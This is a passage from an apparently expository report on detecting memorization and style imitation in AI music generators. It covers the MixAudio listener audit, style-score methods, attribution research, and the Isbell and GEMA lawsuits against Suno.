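The most detailed example so far is the October 2026 audit of MixAudio by Kim and colleagues, who work at Neutune, the Seoul company that built the generator, and at the university KAIST. They searched the training data for matches to 994 generated stems, half of them made from the prompts of training tracks. All the stems were for instruments that carry melody, such as guitars, keyboards and brass, and not for bass or drums. Four detectors (CLAP, MERT, CLEWS and the team's own musicDNA) together flagged 171 stems. Two detectors sometimes matched the same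 stem to different training stems, so the listeners had 213 matches to judge.

### What the listeners hear

Three listeners judged every match. They heard the generated stem, the training stem the detector returned, and the stem the prompt clip came from. The third stem matters because the generated stem may have picked up a resemblance from the prompt. On screen, the listeners saw only a number and the instrument family, and each heard the matches in a different random order.

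They also didn't know which detector had flagged a match. A listener who knows that CLAP usually returns unrelated music might dismiss its matches too quickly, and one who built musicDNA might judge its matches too generously.

The listeners played each stem alone and then with the track's other parts. Notes are easier to pick out in a solo part, but a listener needs the full mix to hear whether a shared figure is the main line or in the background.

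The wording of the question can bias the answers too. Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, asked about a "match" and avoided words like "plagiarism" and "copy". In their experiment, MATCHA, 83 participants, mostly experienced or professional musicians, listened to 300 sets of three short clips. For each set, participants chose which of two clips better matched the third, or neither, separately for melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre.

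The experts agreed most about melody (81.6 percent on average) and least about harmony (75.0 percent). Earlier studies of overall similarity found low agreement, so Batlle-Roca and colleagues conclude that experts agree better when they judge one attribute at a time. That is plausible, but MATCHA didn't include a question about overall similarity, and most of its sets contained a cover version or an alleged plagiarism, which are easier to agree on than random pairs.

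### Six categories

Kim and colleagues sorted the matches into six categories, which are easier to follow with Anna's song as the training recording:

| Category | What the output shares with the training stem | Example | Stems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced recording | The notes and the timbre | Anna's piano part, on what sounds like her piano | 1 |
| Reproduced composition | The notes, in a different timbre, in a part that carries the piece | Her melody on a distorted guitar | 0 |
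| Incidental | The notes, in a different timbre, in a minor part | A background figure of hers on a quiet synthesizer | 0 |
| Duplicate | Everything, but the training stem is a second copy of the prompt's own recording | The prompt is her piano part, which the catalog also holds under another entry | 31 |
| Commonplace | Only stock material | Her chords C, F and G | 139, with unrelated |
| Unrelated | No melody or chord progression | The toy company's lullaby | (see above) |

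Kim and colleagues call the first four categories memorization, which gives them 32 cases. Only one is clear evidence of it, since the other 31 are duplicates that could have come from the prompt. Most duplicates arose because a producer had delivered the same stems twice, first through an intermediary and later under a direct contract. These duplicates hardly matter for Neutune's purpose of paying the right people, because both copies belong to the same rights holder.

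In borderline cases, the listeners decided whether two stems shared a composition by ignoring timbre and comparing the notes. This was hardest with synthesizers, because a filter sweep can sound like an extra note. They allowed duplicates to differ by one or two notes, but when a stem matched except that its final chord was played as an arpeggio, they ruled it a different recording.

Under this scheme, a match counts as a reproduced recording only if the composition matches too. That works for guitar and keyboard parts, but a copied drum break or a singer's shout has little melody or harmony to match. A panel auditing whole songs should therefore judge the recording and the composition separately.

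The rule for commonplace material is harder to defend. The listeners asked themselves whether reusing the shared material in their own music would raise a plagiarism concern. This question brings filtration, a legal idea, into a test for memorization, and the answer depends on what each listener finds familiar. The answers would be easier to check if the listeners marked the notes they thought the stems shared and someone else counted how often those notes occur in unrelated music.

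### When listeners disagree

The final category for each match was the one, out of six, that at least two of the three listeners chose. On five of the 213 matches all three chose differently, and they settled these by listening again together. A panel that does this should keep its original votes, since the most confident listener may have persuaded the others.

All three chose the same category on 178 matches (84 percent), and they agreed on whether a match was a memorization on 191 (90 percent). Those percentages flatter any panel that gives one answer most of the time. Kim and colleagues therefore also report Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

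κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the memorization question, all three listeners agreed on 191 matches and two of the three agreed on the other 22, so on average a pair of listeners agreed about 93 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 62 percent, which gives a kappa of (0.93 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.82. For the six categories, kappa was 0.75. In MATCHA, kappa was about 0.60 for melody, the attribute with the highest agreement, though the two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison.

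### Checking the listeners

Listeners can agree and still be wrong. If three listeners are each right 90 percent of the time and err independently, their majority is right 97 percent of the time. But three colleagues who know the same catalog and wrote the rules together will tend to make the same mistakes, which a majority vote doesn't correct.

A listening test can check its participants by including pairs with known answers. MATCHA included 30 control sets with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a cover version and a random song, and excluded participants who did badly on them. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), which had listeners rate the quality of generated music, gave each person three attention checks and two hidden repeats. It excluded four of 97 recruits for failing the checks. Kim and colleagues describe neither controls nor repeats, so their kappas are the only measure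 of the panel's reliability.

Musically trained listeners need such checks too. In *Optimizing Measures of Melodic Similarity*, Müllensiefen and Frieler had 82 musicology students rate melodies against altered versions, then repeated the test a week later. They kept only the 23 who gave stable ratings and recognized identical melodies as nearly identical. Those 23 agreed closely with one another, but the screening favored people who were likely to agree.

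The filler-control method from fingerprint research is a stricter version of the planted pair. An examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several others known not to match, without knowing which is which. A musical version would mix the suspected source with similar stems added to the catalog after training. A listener who picked one of those stems would clearly be wrong.

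*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha et al., 2025) tested the method on 347 undergraduates. Fillers reduced wrong matches to an innocent suspect's print from 35.7 to 13.2 percent of trials, but also reduced correct matches from 67.7 to 38.5 percent. The likelihood ratio of a match therefore rose from 1.9 to 2.9, while "no match" answers became less reliable and the students more overconfident. Since an audit also needs to trust its negative findings, planting known non-copies as ordinary pairs is probably better. If the panel rejects 60 out of 60 such pairs, its false-alarm rate is probably below 5 percent.

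### Scoring the detectors

Listeners' judgments of the matches can then serve to test the detectors. Recall is the share of confirmed copies that a detector flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were copies. Kim and colleagues also scored two token tests modeled on those of the MusicGen and MusicLM teams.

| Detector | Copies found, of 32 | False flags | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
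| musicDNA | 29 | 30 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| CLEWS | 22 | 38 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| CLAP | 1 | 55 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| MusicLM-style token test | 1 | 33 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| MusicGen-style token test | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

MERT did somewhat better than CLAP. Seven of its 24 flags on training prompts were duplicates, but most of its flags, like CLAP's, were unrelated music.

CLAP's result doesn't necessarily contradict the splicing experiment by Batlle-Roca and colleagues, where it responded to excerpts as short as 1.5 seconds, because only the MixAudio audit required it to pick the true source out of a whole catalog. That is difficult with single instruments, because one clean electric guitar sounds much like another and CLAP responds mainly to timbre. Even among outputs from unseen prompts, one in twenty had a neighbor with a CLAP similarity of at least 0.971, so a real copy could score 0.97 and still rank below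 an unrelated part played on a similar guitar.

The listeners' answers in MATCHA independently support this explanation. On human-made music, CLAP's scores tended to follow the answers about voice, timbre and rhythm, while CoverID's tended to follow those about melody and harmony.

This also weakens the listening tests of the Stable Audio models, where Evans and colleagues and their predecessors used CLAP to select what they listened to. A panel that heard only the 56 MixAudio matches that CLAP flagged would have found one copy and missed 31.

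The lead of musicDNA over CLEWS is less secure. The three listeners co-wrote the paper and so had helped to develop the best-scoring detector. Hiding the detectors' names reduces the risk of bias but doesn't remove it, because the listeners also wrote the rules for judging matches. The rule that commonplace matches don't count as copies determines whether musicDNA beats CLEWS. It excluded ten of CLEWS's flags but only one of musicDNA's. If those had counted as copies, CLEWS's precision would be 32 of 60 (0.53) and musicDNA's 30 of 59 (0.51), and CLEWS would also lead on recall. Excluding stock chord progressions is probably right, since they are weak evidence of copying, but people outside the project should have made that decision.

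Recall is also limited because it covers only the 171 flagged stems, and nobody listened to the other 823. The token tests were not used to choose the 171, so a copy that only they could find would not have counted in their favor.

The overlap between detectors gives a rough idea of how many copies the search missed. musicDNA found 29 of the 32 copies and CLEWS found 22, so they shared at least 19. Bralios and colleagues' two methods had only two in common. The larger overlap suggests that few copies of this kind escaped, but both detectors compare compositions and may share blind spots. Listening to a random sample of unflagged stems would be more convincing. Even if a sample of 100 contained no copies, there could still be about 24 among the 823, which would lower musicDNA's recall to about 0.5.

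### The one reproduced recording

All three listeners agreed on the one reproduced recording, which both musicDNA and CLEWS had flagged. Kim and colleagues reran the generator with a different seed each time, a number that determines its random choices. The reproduction recurred in all eight reruns with the original context and in none without it.

They judged these repeats with musicDNA instead of by ear, counting a repeat when its distance from the training stem was below the flagging threshold. About half of musicDNA's flags in the audit were false, but those came from searching the whole catalog. Eight false matches in a row to one particular stem would be very unlikely.

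Kim and colleagues presume that the reproduction recurred because the model had seen exactly this context in training. But the search excluded the stems of the track that supplied the context, so the reproduced stem came from a different track. Perhaps the two tracks share an accompaniment, in which case the context may have supplied part of the music as well as triggering the memory. Retraining the model without the reproduced stem would settle whether the reproduction depended on it, and trying another context in the same key and tempo would be an easier check.

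The audit was also more likely to find a case like this one than a song the model reproduces less often. The team generated each stem only once, so they would usually have missed a song that the model reproduces in one output out of 50. One reproduction in 497 stems from training prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 90, and the rate could be higher if the detectors missed any.

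### Copies in a new timbre

The audit found no composition reproduced in a different timbre, so it can't show how well any detector finds such copies. They may be the most important kind of copy for a music generator that sings. MixAudio never generates vocals and takes no lyrics, and Kim and colleagues expect that adding vocals and lyrics would lead to such copies.

Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) made such cases deliberately in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*. They had three open generators remake excerpts from 70 real plagiarism disputes, using text prompts unrelated to the original style. CLEWS found 95 percent of the originals that the team had shifted in pitch or tempo, but only 15 percent of the AI remakes, with a precision of 84 percent. The team had set the threshold to avoid false accusations, which lowers recall.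 A classifier trained on the differences between embeddings found 56.5 percent of the remakes, with a precision of 75 percent.

These figures are worrying for anyone who relies on CLEWS to find a hidden melody. But the researchers counted a pair as plagiarism because of how they had made it, and no panel confirmed that the original was still audible. In MATCHA, Batlle-Roca's team used Stable Audio Open to make clips that should have resembled a reference track, and experts mostly answered that neither clip matched. Some of the remakes may be no closer to their sources. But for songs with singing, the researchers mixed the original vocals back in at an altered pitch and tempo, so CLEWS probably did miss many real matches. Koutsikos and colleagues recommend using their system to choose cases for expert review.

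### What trained musicologists would add

Listeners have the most trouble judging harmony. In *Beyond File-Level Splits*, they said they were unable to judge it in 607 of 4,800 ratings, compared with 222 for melody and 24 for rhythm. MATCHA's musicians also agreed least about harmony. A musicologist can write down the chords and check whether two stems share an unusual voicing (the way a chord's notes are spread out) or just the same common chords.

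Transcription also lets others check a judgment. It replaces "these sound the same" with a list of notes that another expert can dispute and a program can use to calculate PMI or rarity. It also guards against the influence of matching keys and instruments, which McBrearty warns about. Kim's listeners had to concentrate to ignore timbre, whereas a musicologist can play both transcribed parts on the same piano.

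Musicologists would also search for earlier music before calling a figure commonplace, whereas Kim's listeners relied on their sense of what would raise a plagiarism concern. But musicologists could not have resolved the 31 duplicates, because only an experiment on the model can do that.

Kim and colleagues recruited 17 music students, but only to rate the sound of the stems and how well they fitted the prompt and context. An outside panel could feasibly have judged the matches. Every section of music in the audit was 40 seconds or shorter, so a listener could play every recording in all 213 matches, alone and in context, in about 14 hours. A few more hours would cover planted pairs and a sample of the 823 stems that nobody heard.

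## Measuring imitation of style

The claim that a model imitates an artist needs a separate measurement with its own controls. A panel that rejects every match has shown, at best, that the outputs copy no song it could find, which leaves open whether they imitate anybody. The toy company's lullaby might sound like Anna in particular, like any singer at a piano, or like nobody.

### Two scores

Suppose that Anna has released 40 songs. The tester also collects songs by 20 comparable artists, all of whom sing soft lullabies at a piano, and calculates two scores for each output:

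style score = average similarity to Anna's songs − average similarity to the songs of the closest comparable artist

song score = highest similarity to any one of Anna's songs

CLAP and MERT suit the style score because they respond mainly to timbre. The song score needs a version-identification model instead, such as CLEWS, applied to short windows.

To calibrate the detector, the tester scores each of Anna's 40 songs against the other 39. If most of her songs get a positive style score and most songs by the comparable artists get a negative one, the detector can tell her apart from them. Otherwise, the detector can't measure her style, and the test stops. The song scores within her catalog show how similar her songs are to one another without being copies. An output imitates Anna without copying her if its style score falls within the range of her songs' style scores and its song score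 is no higher than theirs usually are.

Say that her songs have style scores between +0.03 and +0.15, and that 38 of the 40 have song scores below 0.50. Four outputs, with invented scores, might look like this:

| Output | Style score | Song score | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new lullaby, soft voice and piano | +0.09 | 0.38 | Imitates her style, copies none of her songs |
| A near-exact copy of her recording | +0.12 | 0.97 | Reproduces the recording |
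| Her tune played as heavy metal | −0.21 | 0.88 | Reproduces the composition in another style |
| An instrumental techno track | −0.26 | 0.14 | Neither |

If 15 of Anna's own songs score at least 0.38, the control formula gives the lullaby (1 + 15) / (40 + 1), or 39 percent, which is unremarkable. None of her songs reaches 0.88, so the metal version gets 1/41, or 2.4 percent, the smallest value that 40 songs allow. The near-exact copy has the highest style score of the four, so a high style score can't establish style imitation until the song score has ruled out copying.

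A lullaby in Anna's style but with another songwriter's melody would get the same result as the first row. To count as style imitation, an output also has to go unmatched in a composition-level search of the whole training data, like the one Kim and colleagues ran with musicDNA and CLEWS.

The choice of comparable artists matters most. If they were twenty rappers, any piano lullaby would seem to imitate Anna, though it would only share her genre. To test for imitation of a genre, the tester compares the output with other genres instead. The tester also needs to remove live versions and remixes from Anna's catalog, because they would give one of her own songs a song score near 1 and raise the threshold enough for the test to miss a real copy.

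The style may also come from the user's prompt. Someone who asks for a soft female voice over slow piano unintentionally describes Anna's records. The tester should compare outputs from a prompt that refers to her with outputs from a prompt that describes only the genre, and score every output.

### Artists in the lyrics

Vohra and colleagues tested ACE-Step 1.5 and found that lyrics alone can point to an artist. They traced that signal through the model, from the lyrics to the finished audio.

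ACE-Step's lyric encoder, an eight-layer transformer, turns the words into numbers that a diffusion network uses while it removes noise from the audio. The researchers supplied no caption, tempo or key. They recorded the numbers at each stage, averaged them over the whole song, and trained a linear probe to identify the artist. A linear probe is a classifier that only weights and adds its inputs, so it can do little computation of its own. The researchers always tested it on songs left out of its training, so it couldn't succeed by learning individual songs.

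| Input to the classifier | Correct artist, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 1% |
| Word counts | 8.5% |
| Word embeddings, before the lyric encoder | 15.3% |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 34.4% |
| Lyric information as the diffusion network receives it | 29.2% |
| Generated audio | 10.9% |
| The original recordings | 44.9% |

The last two rows use embeddings from MuQ-MuLan, a network for music audio. With CLAP, the figures fell to 4.3 percent for generated audio and 22.4 percent for the originals. With either network, the outputs show a slight resemblance to the artist, but much less than the artist's own recordings do.

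The probe might have been detecting genre, which a similar probe identified 76 percent of the time. Vohra and colleagues therefore repeated the test within each of five genres, with 20 artists in each, so that guessing would be right 5 percent of the time. Working from the encoder, the probe named the right artist 34 percent of the time for country and 59 percent for hip-hop, though word counts alone reached 40 percent in hip-hop. Working from the generated audio, its accuracy ranged from 13 percent for pop to 21 percent for rock, so genre explains only part of the signal.

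Vohra and colleagues conclude that the model learned to distinguish artists in training. The rise from 15 to 34 percent only partly supports this. An average of word embeddings ignores word order, while the encoder processes each word in context, so some of the gain may come from better handling of language rather than any knowledge of artists. Testing lyrics that the same artists wrote after the model was trained would help separate these explanations. The audio result has a similar problem, because the outputs contain the sung words, and a dense rap verse sounds different from a slow country chorus in anyone's voice. Giving the same lyrics to a generator with none of these artists in its training data would show how much of the 10.9 percent comes from the words.

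The paper's most useful result for separating imitation from replication concerns ACE-Step's optional language model, which reads the lyrics and writes a caption, tempo and key for the song. Vohra and colleagues generated every song with and without this language model, then used CLEWS to rank all 2,000 original recordings by similarity to each output.

| | Without caption | With caption | By chance |
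|---|---|---|---|
| Correct artist from audio, all genres | 10.9% | 10.1% | 1% |
| Correct artist from audio, rock only | 20.8% | 13.0% | 5% |
| Original recording among the 10 closest | 2.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |

With the caption, the outputs became harder to attribute to an artist (a lower style score) but easier to match to a particular song (a higher song score). The overall drop in artist accuracy is small enough to be noise, but the drop in rock is not. The number of songs whose original ranked in the top ten rose from about 44 to 110. Getting the genre right can't explain that rise, because each genre has 400 songs, so perfect sorting by genre would put the original in the top ten only 2.5 percent of the time.

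In informal listening, the researchers found that the captioned songs were closer to the originals in music and structure but often had the wrong kind of voice or instruments. They suggest that the caption may help the model recognize a song and reproduce something like a cover. That is plausible, but neither the training data nor a proper listening test confirms it. Both sets of outputs used the same lyrics, so the lyrics can't explain the difference between them, though they may explain some of the matches in both.

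### One person's voice

A voice differs from a genre because it belongs to one person, and from a melody because it is present in everything that person sings. An output can imitate Anna's voice in a new song without copying any existing song, but her voice is more personal than her liking for soft pianos. Copyright doesn't protect a voice, as the actors who sued Lovo found.

A tester can adapt the style score by removing the accompaniment and replacing CLAP with a model that recognizes singers. The comparable artists should have a similar range, accent and manner. Listeners can then check the result with a lineup. They hear the generated voice and, without knowing whose name was in the prompt, pick the closest match from Anna and several similar singers. If they choose her no more often than chance, the model has produced a voice of her type rather than her own.

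Nobody has published such a test for Suno, though a lawsuit now depends on the question. On August 31, 2026, the Americana singer Jason Isbell sued Suno in federal court in Boston with the musicians David Lowery, Guy Forsyth and Eduardo Calle. The suit has 17 counts but no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno*. It relies on the right of publicity, a state-law right to control the commercial use of one's name and identity, and on an Illinois law that protects biometric data. The plaintiffs disclaim ownership of any style, including country music and Americana. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that no claim depends on showing that an output reproduces a recording.

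The plaintiffs allege instead that when a user enters a musician's name, Suno's product generates a song, a written description and a picture that evoke the musician. Typing only "jason isbell" into version 5 produced "Paper Bell", a song with fingerpicked acoustic guitar that, according to the plaintiffs, imitates Isbell's clear voice and country twang. Typing "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz, with a picture of a saxophone among palm trees. Typing "buddy guy" into version 5.5 produced a slow Chicago blues that the plaintiffs say has Guy's timbre, register and phrasing.

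The plaintiffs argue that because the prompts contained only a name, the identifying features must come from how Suno built and trained its system. A name-only prompt does rule out the user as the source, but it doesn't establish what the system learned. Most of the descriptions they cite, such as the "1970s soft rock singer-songwriter" that Suno returned for Carly Simon, would fit many artists. A system could also learn to connect Calle's name with saxophones from text about him, without any of his recordings. The Buddy Guy example is stronger because it concerns how one man sings, but the plaintiffs don't compare it with outputs from a prompt that asks only for Chicago blues. Their lawyers also chose the examples from a larger set, so it's impossible to tell how often a name produces a likeness.

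Suno said in July that it doesn't use artists' names as a category of training metadata, and that its filters block their use in prompts. The plaintiffs say the filters often let names through. They also describe a pop-up that replaced the prompt "taylor swift" with four genres, including country pop and synth-pop.

Suno released version 6 in September. *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (ArtistDirect, 2026) reports that the company retrained its models from scratch on data about users' preferences and music from partners such as Warner Music Group and BMG, and that its chief executive said the models contain nothing from Universal or Sony. Those two labels allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music, according to *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026).

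An amended complaint of November 24 added 16 plaintiffs, among them The Chicks and the estate of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón, and extended the claims to the new model. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) describes two of the new examples. The name "Franz Nicolay" produced accordion-led folk-punk, and "Willie Colón" produced salsa with trombones and his name in the lyrics. Suno denies that its models imitate artists, and a spokesperson said the current ones convert a name into a general description of musical characteristics.

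The examples fit that account fairly well, since accordion-led folk-punk is a general description. The name in the lyrics suggests that at least the lyric-writing part of the system receives the prompt as typed, but this isn't evidence about the singing. The examples also don't show that version 6 was trained on unlicensed recordings, because the system could have learned what kind of music Colón played from text or from other people's salsa.

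A controlled comparison could test Suno's denial directly. The tester would generate one set of songs from Nicolay's name and another from the description that Suno's system produces for it, then compare both sets with his records and with those of other accordion-playing punks. If the songs made from his name are closer to his music, the name gives the model more than a genre. If the two sets score alike, Suno's explanation holds for the music. The plaintiffs might still win, because they also object to the commercial use of the names. They argue that a label's license to use a recording doesn't include the performer's identity. On that argument, licensed training data would settle whether the model had access to the recordings but wouldn't resolve the plaintiffs' claim.

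The courts have not reached these questions. Suno asked the judge to dismiss the first complaint, arguing that using an artist's name to describe a style is protected speech (Klein, 2026, *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*). Judge Angel Kelley denied the motion on November 25 because the complaint had been amended, without ruling on that argument.

The biometric claim could complicate testing. The plaintiffs allege that Suno measured and stored singers' pitch contours, breath dynamics and formants (the resonances of the vocal tract), and that these measurements amount to voiceprints, which Illinois law protects. A tester who measures voice likeness has to take similar measurements, and may also need the singers' consent.

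### Influence spread over many songs

An output can be clearly close to an artist's catalog without being close to any single song in it. The new lullaby might take its pace from one group of Anna's songs, its phrasing from another and its chords from half the lullabies in the training data. Compared with any one of these songs, it looks like an unrelated piece in the same genre. Forensic musicologists have no procedure for this, because they always compare two works. Even in the "Blurred Lines" case, the Gaye family had to name one song as the one copied from.

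Training-data attribution starts from the model instead of the resemblance. It applies the idea of counterfactual memorization to a particular output:

influence of a song = log-probability of the output with the song in the training data − log-probability without it

An artist's catalog can strongly influence an output even when each song has little effect. Suppose that removing any one of Anna's 40 songs lowers the log-probability of the lullaby by 0.05, making it about 5 percent less likely. If the influences add up, removing all 40 lowers the log-probability by 2, making the lullaby about one-seventh as likely.

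Researchers usually estimate this difference without retraining. One way is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to forget chosen examples and measures how its behavior changes. Sony AI's *Protecting Creator’s Rights in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using unlearning on a text-to-music diffusion model that the company's researchers trained on 115,000 tracks. They ranked training tracks by their contribution to an output, and believe theirs is the first such work on a model of this type with a large and varied collection. This shows that the method can run at this scale, but Sony AI gives no figure for how well the rankings agree with actual retraining, so they are hard to trust. Sony also has an interest in the subject, since its record company is suing Suno.

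Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, did check their estimates against retraining, using models that generate notes rather than sound. One was a Music Transformer trained on 5,000 excerpts of piano music, and the other was a model trained on 28,000 excerpts of pop songs, written out as melody and chords. They used gradients to estimate each training piece's influence, meaning how a small change in the weight given to that piece would change the model's parameters, and so the probability of the output. They then removed random groups of pieces, retrained the models, and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. For the pop model, the better of two methods reached a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random scores got about 0.

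They gave the same test to three measures of similarity. The correlation with the effect of retraining was 0.014 for CLAP, 0.016 for MERT and 0.068 for PMI. On average, a training piece's similarity to an output is almost no help in predicting whether the piece made that output more likely.

The few training pieces with the highest estimated influence were an exception, as they were much more similar to the outputs than the rest by all three measures. In a listening study, participants rated how similar generated pieces sounded to training pieces from different points in the influence ranking. Their ratings were also highest at the top of the ranking, but they fell in the middle and rose again at the bottom, so some training pieces that sound like an output apparently made that output less likely.

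This U shape helps explain the near-zero correlations. A measure that is high at both ends of a ranking will correlate little with it, even if the measure detects strong influence of either kind. Similarity can therefore be informative despite these correlations, but it doesn't distinguish the pieces that helped from those that hindered, and it misses the large middle group, where each piece contributes a little.

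Deng and colleagues use "hidden influencers" for training pieces that had high estimated influence on a generated piece but sounded unlike it. A model retrained without these pieces gave the generated piece a lower probability than a model retrained without the same number of randomly chosen pieces. A royalty scheme based on resemblance would pay the composers of the hidden influencers nothing. Similarity is therefore a reasonable tool for finding memorized songs, where the influence is concentrated, but a poor one for measuring how much a model learned from a style.

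Attribution scores also have serious weaknesses. A rank correlation of 0.41 for groups of pieces means that the estimates account for roughly 17 percent of the variation in the ranking. Scores for individual songs, which would be needed to set royalties or decide a lawsuit, could be less accurate. The experiments used only notes, so they don't measure the influence of a singer's voice or a producer's sound.

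Part of the problem is the definition of influence. Songs in a common style can substitute for each other, as the forty covers did for Anna's recording, so each may get a low score even when the influence of the whole catalog is much larger than the sum of those scores. High influence also doesn't necessarily mean borrowing. A piece that taught the model how cadences work would make many outputs more likely, including ones in which no listener would hear any trace of it.

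For a claim about one artist, removing the entire catalog makes more sense than scoring each song. A developer could retrain a smaller model without any of Anna's 40 songs, or their covers, and generate lullabies from the same prompts. If the style scores fall to the level of the comparable artists, the model had learned her style from her records. If the scores hardly change, it could have learned her style from her imitators or from the genre, and her claim to have shaped the outputs is weak even if they sound very much like her.

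An outsider can't run that experiment. Deng and colleagues conclude that audits that test only whether an output sounds like a given artist can't support fair payment, and that regulators should require access to the training process. They are probably right about measuring contribution, but outsiders need only the outputs and Anna's records to determine whether an output sounds more like her than like her peers, and whether it contains one of her songs.

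## A full case: GEMA v. Suno

GEMA, the collecting society that licenses music for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued Suno in January 2025 over six hit songs. On July 31, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) upheld most of its claims. RAUE, the law firm that represented GEMA, calls this the first European court decision on copyrighted music in generative AI systems. The judges recorded what GEMA typed into Suno, how often it did so, and how they reasoned from six recordings to a finding of memorization, so outsiders can check most of the steps.

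### Six songs, 338 prompts

The songs are "Atemlos durch die Nacht" ("Breathless Through the Night"), which Helene Fischer made famous; Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin"; Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young"; and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued over the compositions, not the lyrics or the recordings.

Suno did not dispute that it had trained on all six. It took them from YouTube by getting around the rolling cipher, which hides each audio file's address to prevent downloads. So access, the issue on which Ronald Selle lost to the Bee Gees, was not in question.

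Employees of GEMA and of its lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a few words describing its style into versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno. They specified no melody, chords, rhythm or arrangement. They ran each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times, and Suno returned two recordings each time. GEMA gave the court one recording per song.

| Song | Style in the prompt | Prompts | Recordings | Submitted |
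|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 | 1 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 | 1 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 | 1 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 | 1 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | | 338 | 676 | 6 |

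GEMA had its recordings by January 17, 2025, when its lawyers sent Suno a warning letter with a link to the files. In February, a Reddit user was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics. Suno says it now blocks copyrighted lyrics, so an outsider who repeated GEMA's test on the website today would probably be testing that filter.

### The German standard

Under European law, which German courts apply here, copyright protects a song if it expresses its author's free creative choices. The simplest tone sequences and familiar rhythms aren't protected on their own, but an author can combine them into something original. Melody, harmony, rhythm, tempo, arrangement and the composer's use of instruments can all contribute to that originality. *Gray v. Hudson* was stricter about instruments, since the Ninth Circuit treated the choice of synthesizer as part of the performance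 or recording.

The court's test for infringement is whether an average music listener can recognize creative elements of the original in the new piece. The overall impression doesn't matter, and one small part is enough if it is creative in its own right. A later author is free to use an older song only if the new one keeps a sufficient distance, meaning that none of the original's creative elements remain recognizable in it.

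The judges counted themselves among the listeners whose perception matters. They played all the songs and outputs at a hearing on March 9, 2026, and studied reports and notated extracts from each side's experts. Suno asked the court to appoint experts on originality and recognizability. The judges refused both requests, reasoning that originality requires a court expert only in exceptional cases, such as an extremely short sequence, and that average listeners need no expert to recognize a song.

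They also held that recognizability has the same effect as American substantial similarity, because both tests look for protected elements and then ask an ordinary listener. That conclusion seems hasty. Under American law, the defendant must have taken a substantial amount, while the German test requires only one recognizable creative element. In the Ninth Circuit, an expert comparison must also show similarity, separately from the listener's impression, whereas in Munich the same people made both assessments at once.

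### What the judges found original

The Munich Regional Court I described "Atemlos" as unusually dramatic for a Schlager. The song is in B major and has a distinct verse, pre-chorus, chorus and post-chorus, with the post-chorus following every chorus. The melody grows from one section to the next. The verse opens on two notes, B and D♯, which are scale degrees 1 and 3. The pre-chorus extends them to 1-3-5. The chorus starts on a high B and falls, landing on the third of each chord, and the post-chorus extends the opening to 1-3-5-2, with a new top note. From the pre-chorus on, the phrases end on G♯ minor, where a listener would expect the home chord.

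Suno's lawyers cited prior art for the leap to the high note, including a piece from 1899 and songs by Rosanne Cash and Noah Cyrus. The judges replied that the transition in those pieces is much less dramatic, explosive and triumphant. That was the judges' impression, and nobody counted how often such a leap occurs in pop melodies. But Suno's own expert also found parts of the song original, including the hook on the words "bis ein neuer Tag erwacht" ("until a new day awakens").

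"Daddy Cool" is much simpler. The verse and chorus have eight bars each, made of repeated four-bar phrases, over a familiar chord sequence in F minor. The judges found creativity in a kind of dialogue between the verse and chorus. In the verse, the singers enter just after the start of the bar, as if asking a question, and in the chorus they sing the same notes on the first beat, as if answering it. The judges also credited the bass riff and the string melodies. Suno's expert considered the string melodies original but saw very little creativity in the vocal line.

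### Comparing the outputs

For the comparison, the judges relied mainly on transcriptions by GEMA's expert, which set the original above the output. Suno's expert transcribed only a few passages differently. The "Atemlos" output has the same key and tempo as the original, and the judges went through it section by section:

| Section | What the output keeps | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verse | The rhythm, and the position and function of the opening motif | Several notes, and one chord change |
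| Pre-chorus | Nearly the whole melody | It closes on the home chord and omits the leap to the high B |
| Chorus | A nearly identical melody, the chords, and the ending on G♯ minor | An accompanying figure falls on a different chord |
| Post-chorus | The chords and the rising motif | A few notes near the ends of phrases |
| Interlude | A rising, syncopated line | It starts a bar and a half earlier and spans a smaller range |

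The output also lacks the original's intro and short outro. The judges concluded that it reproduces the song's whole dramatic design and follows the same emotional arc.

The judges were more cautious about "Daddy Cool." They saw "no doubt" about the other five songs, then added that the original elements of "Daddy Cool" are recognizable too. The output keeps the sung phrases with small changes. In the verse, the answering phrase has exactly the same rhythm but not all the same notes. The bass riff loses its passing notes, the third chord of the sequence changes, and a keyboard replaces the funk guitar. The string parts are different, though the judges heard a correspondence in their function and character. They called the result a simplified but complete version of the original.

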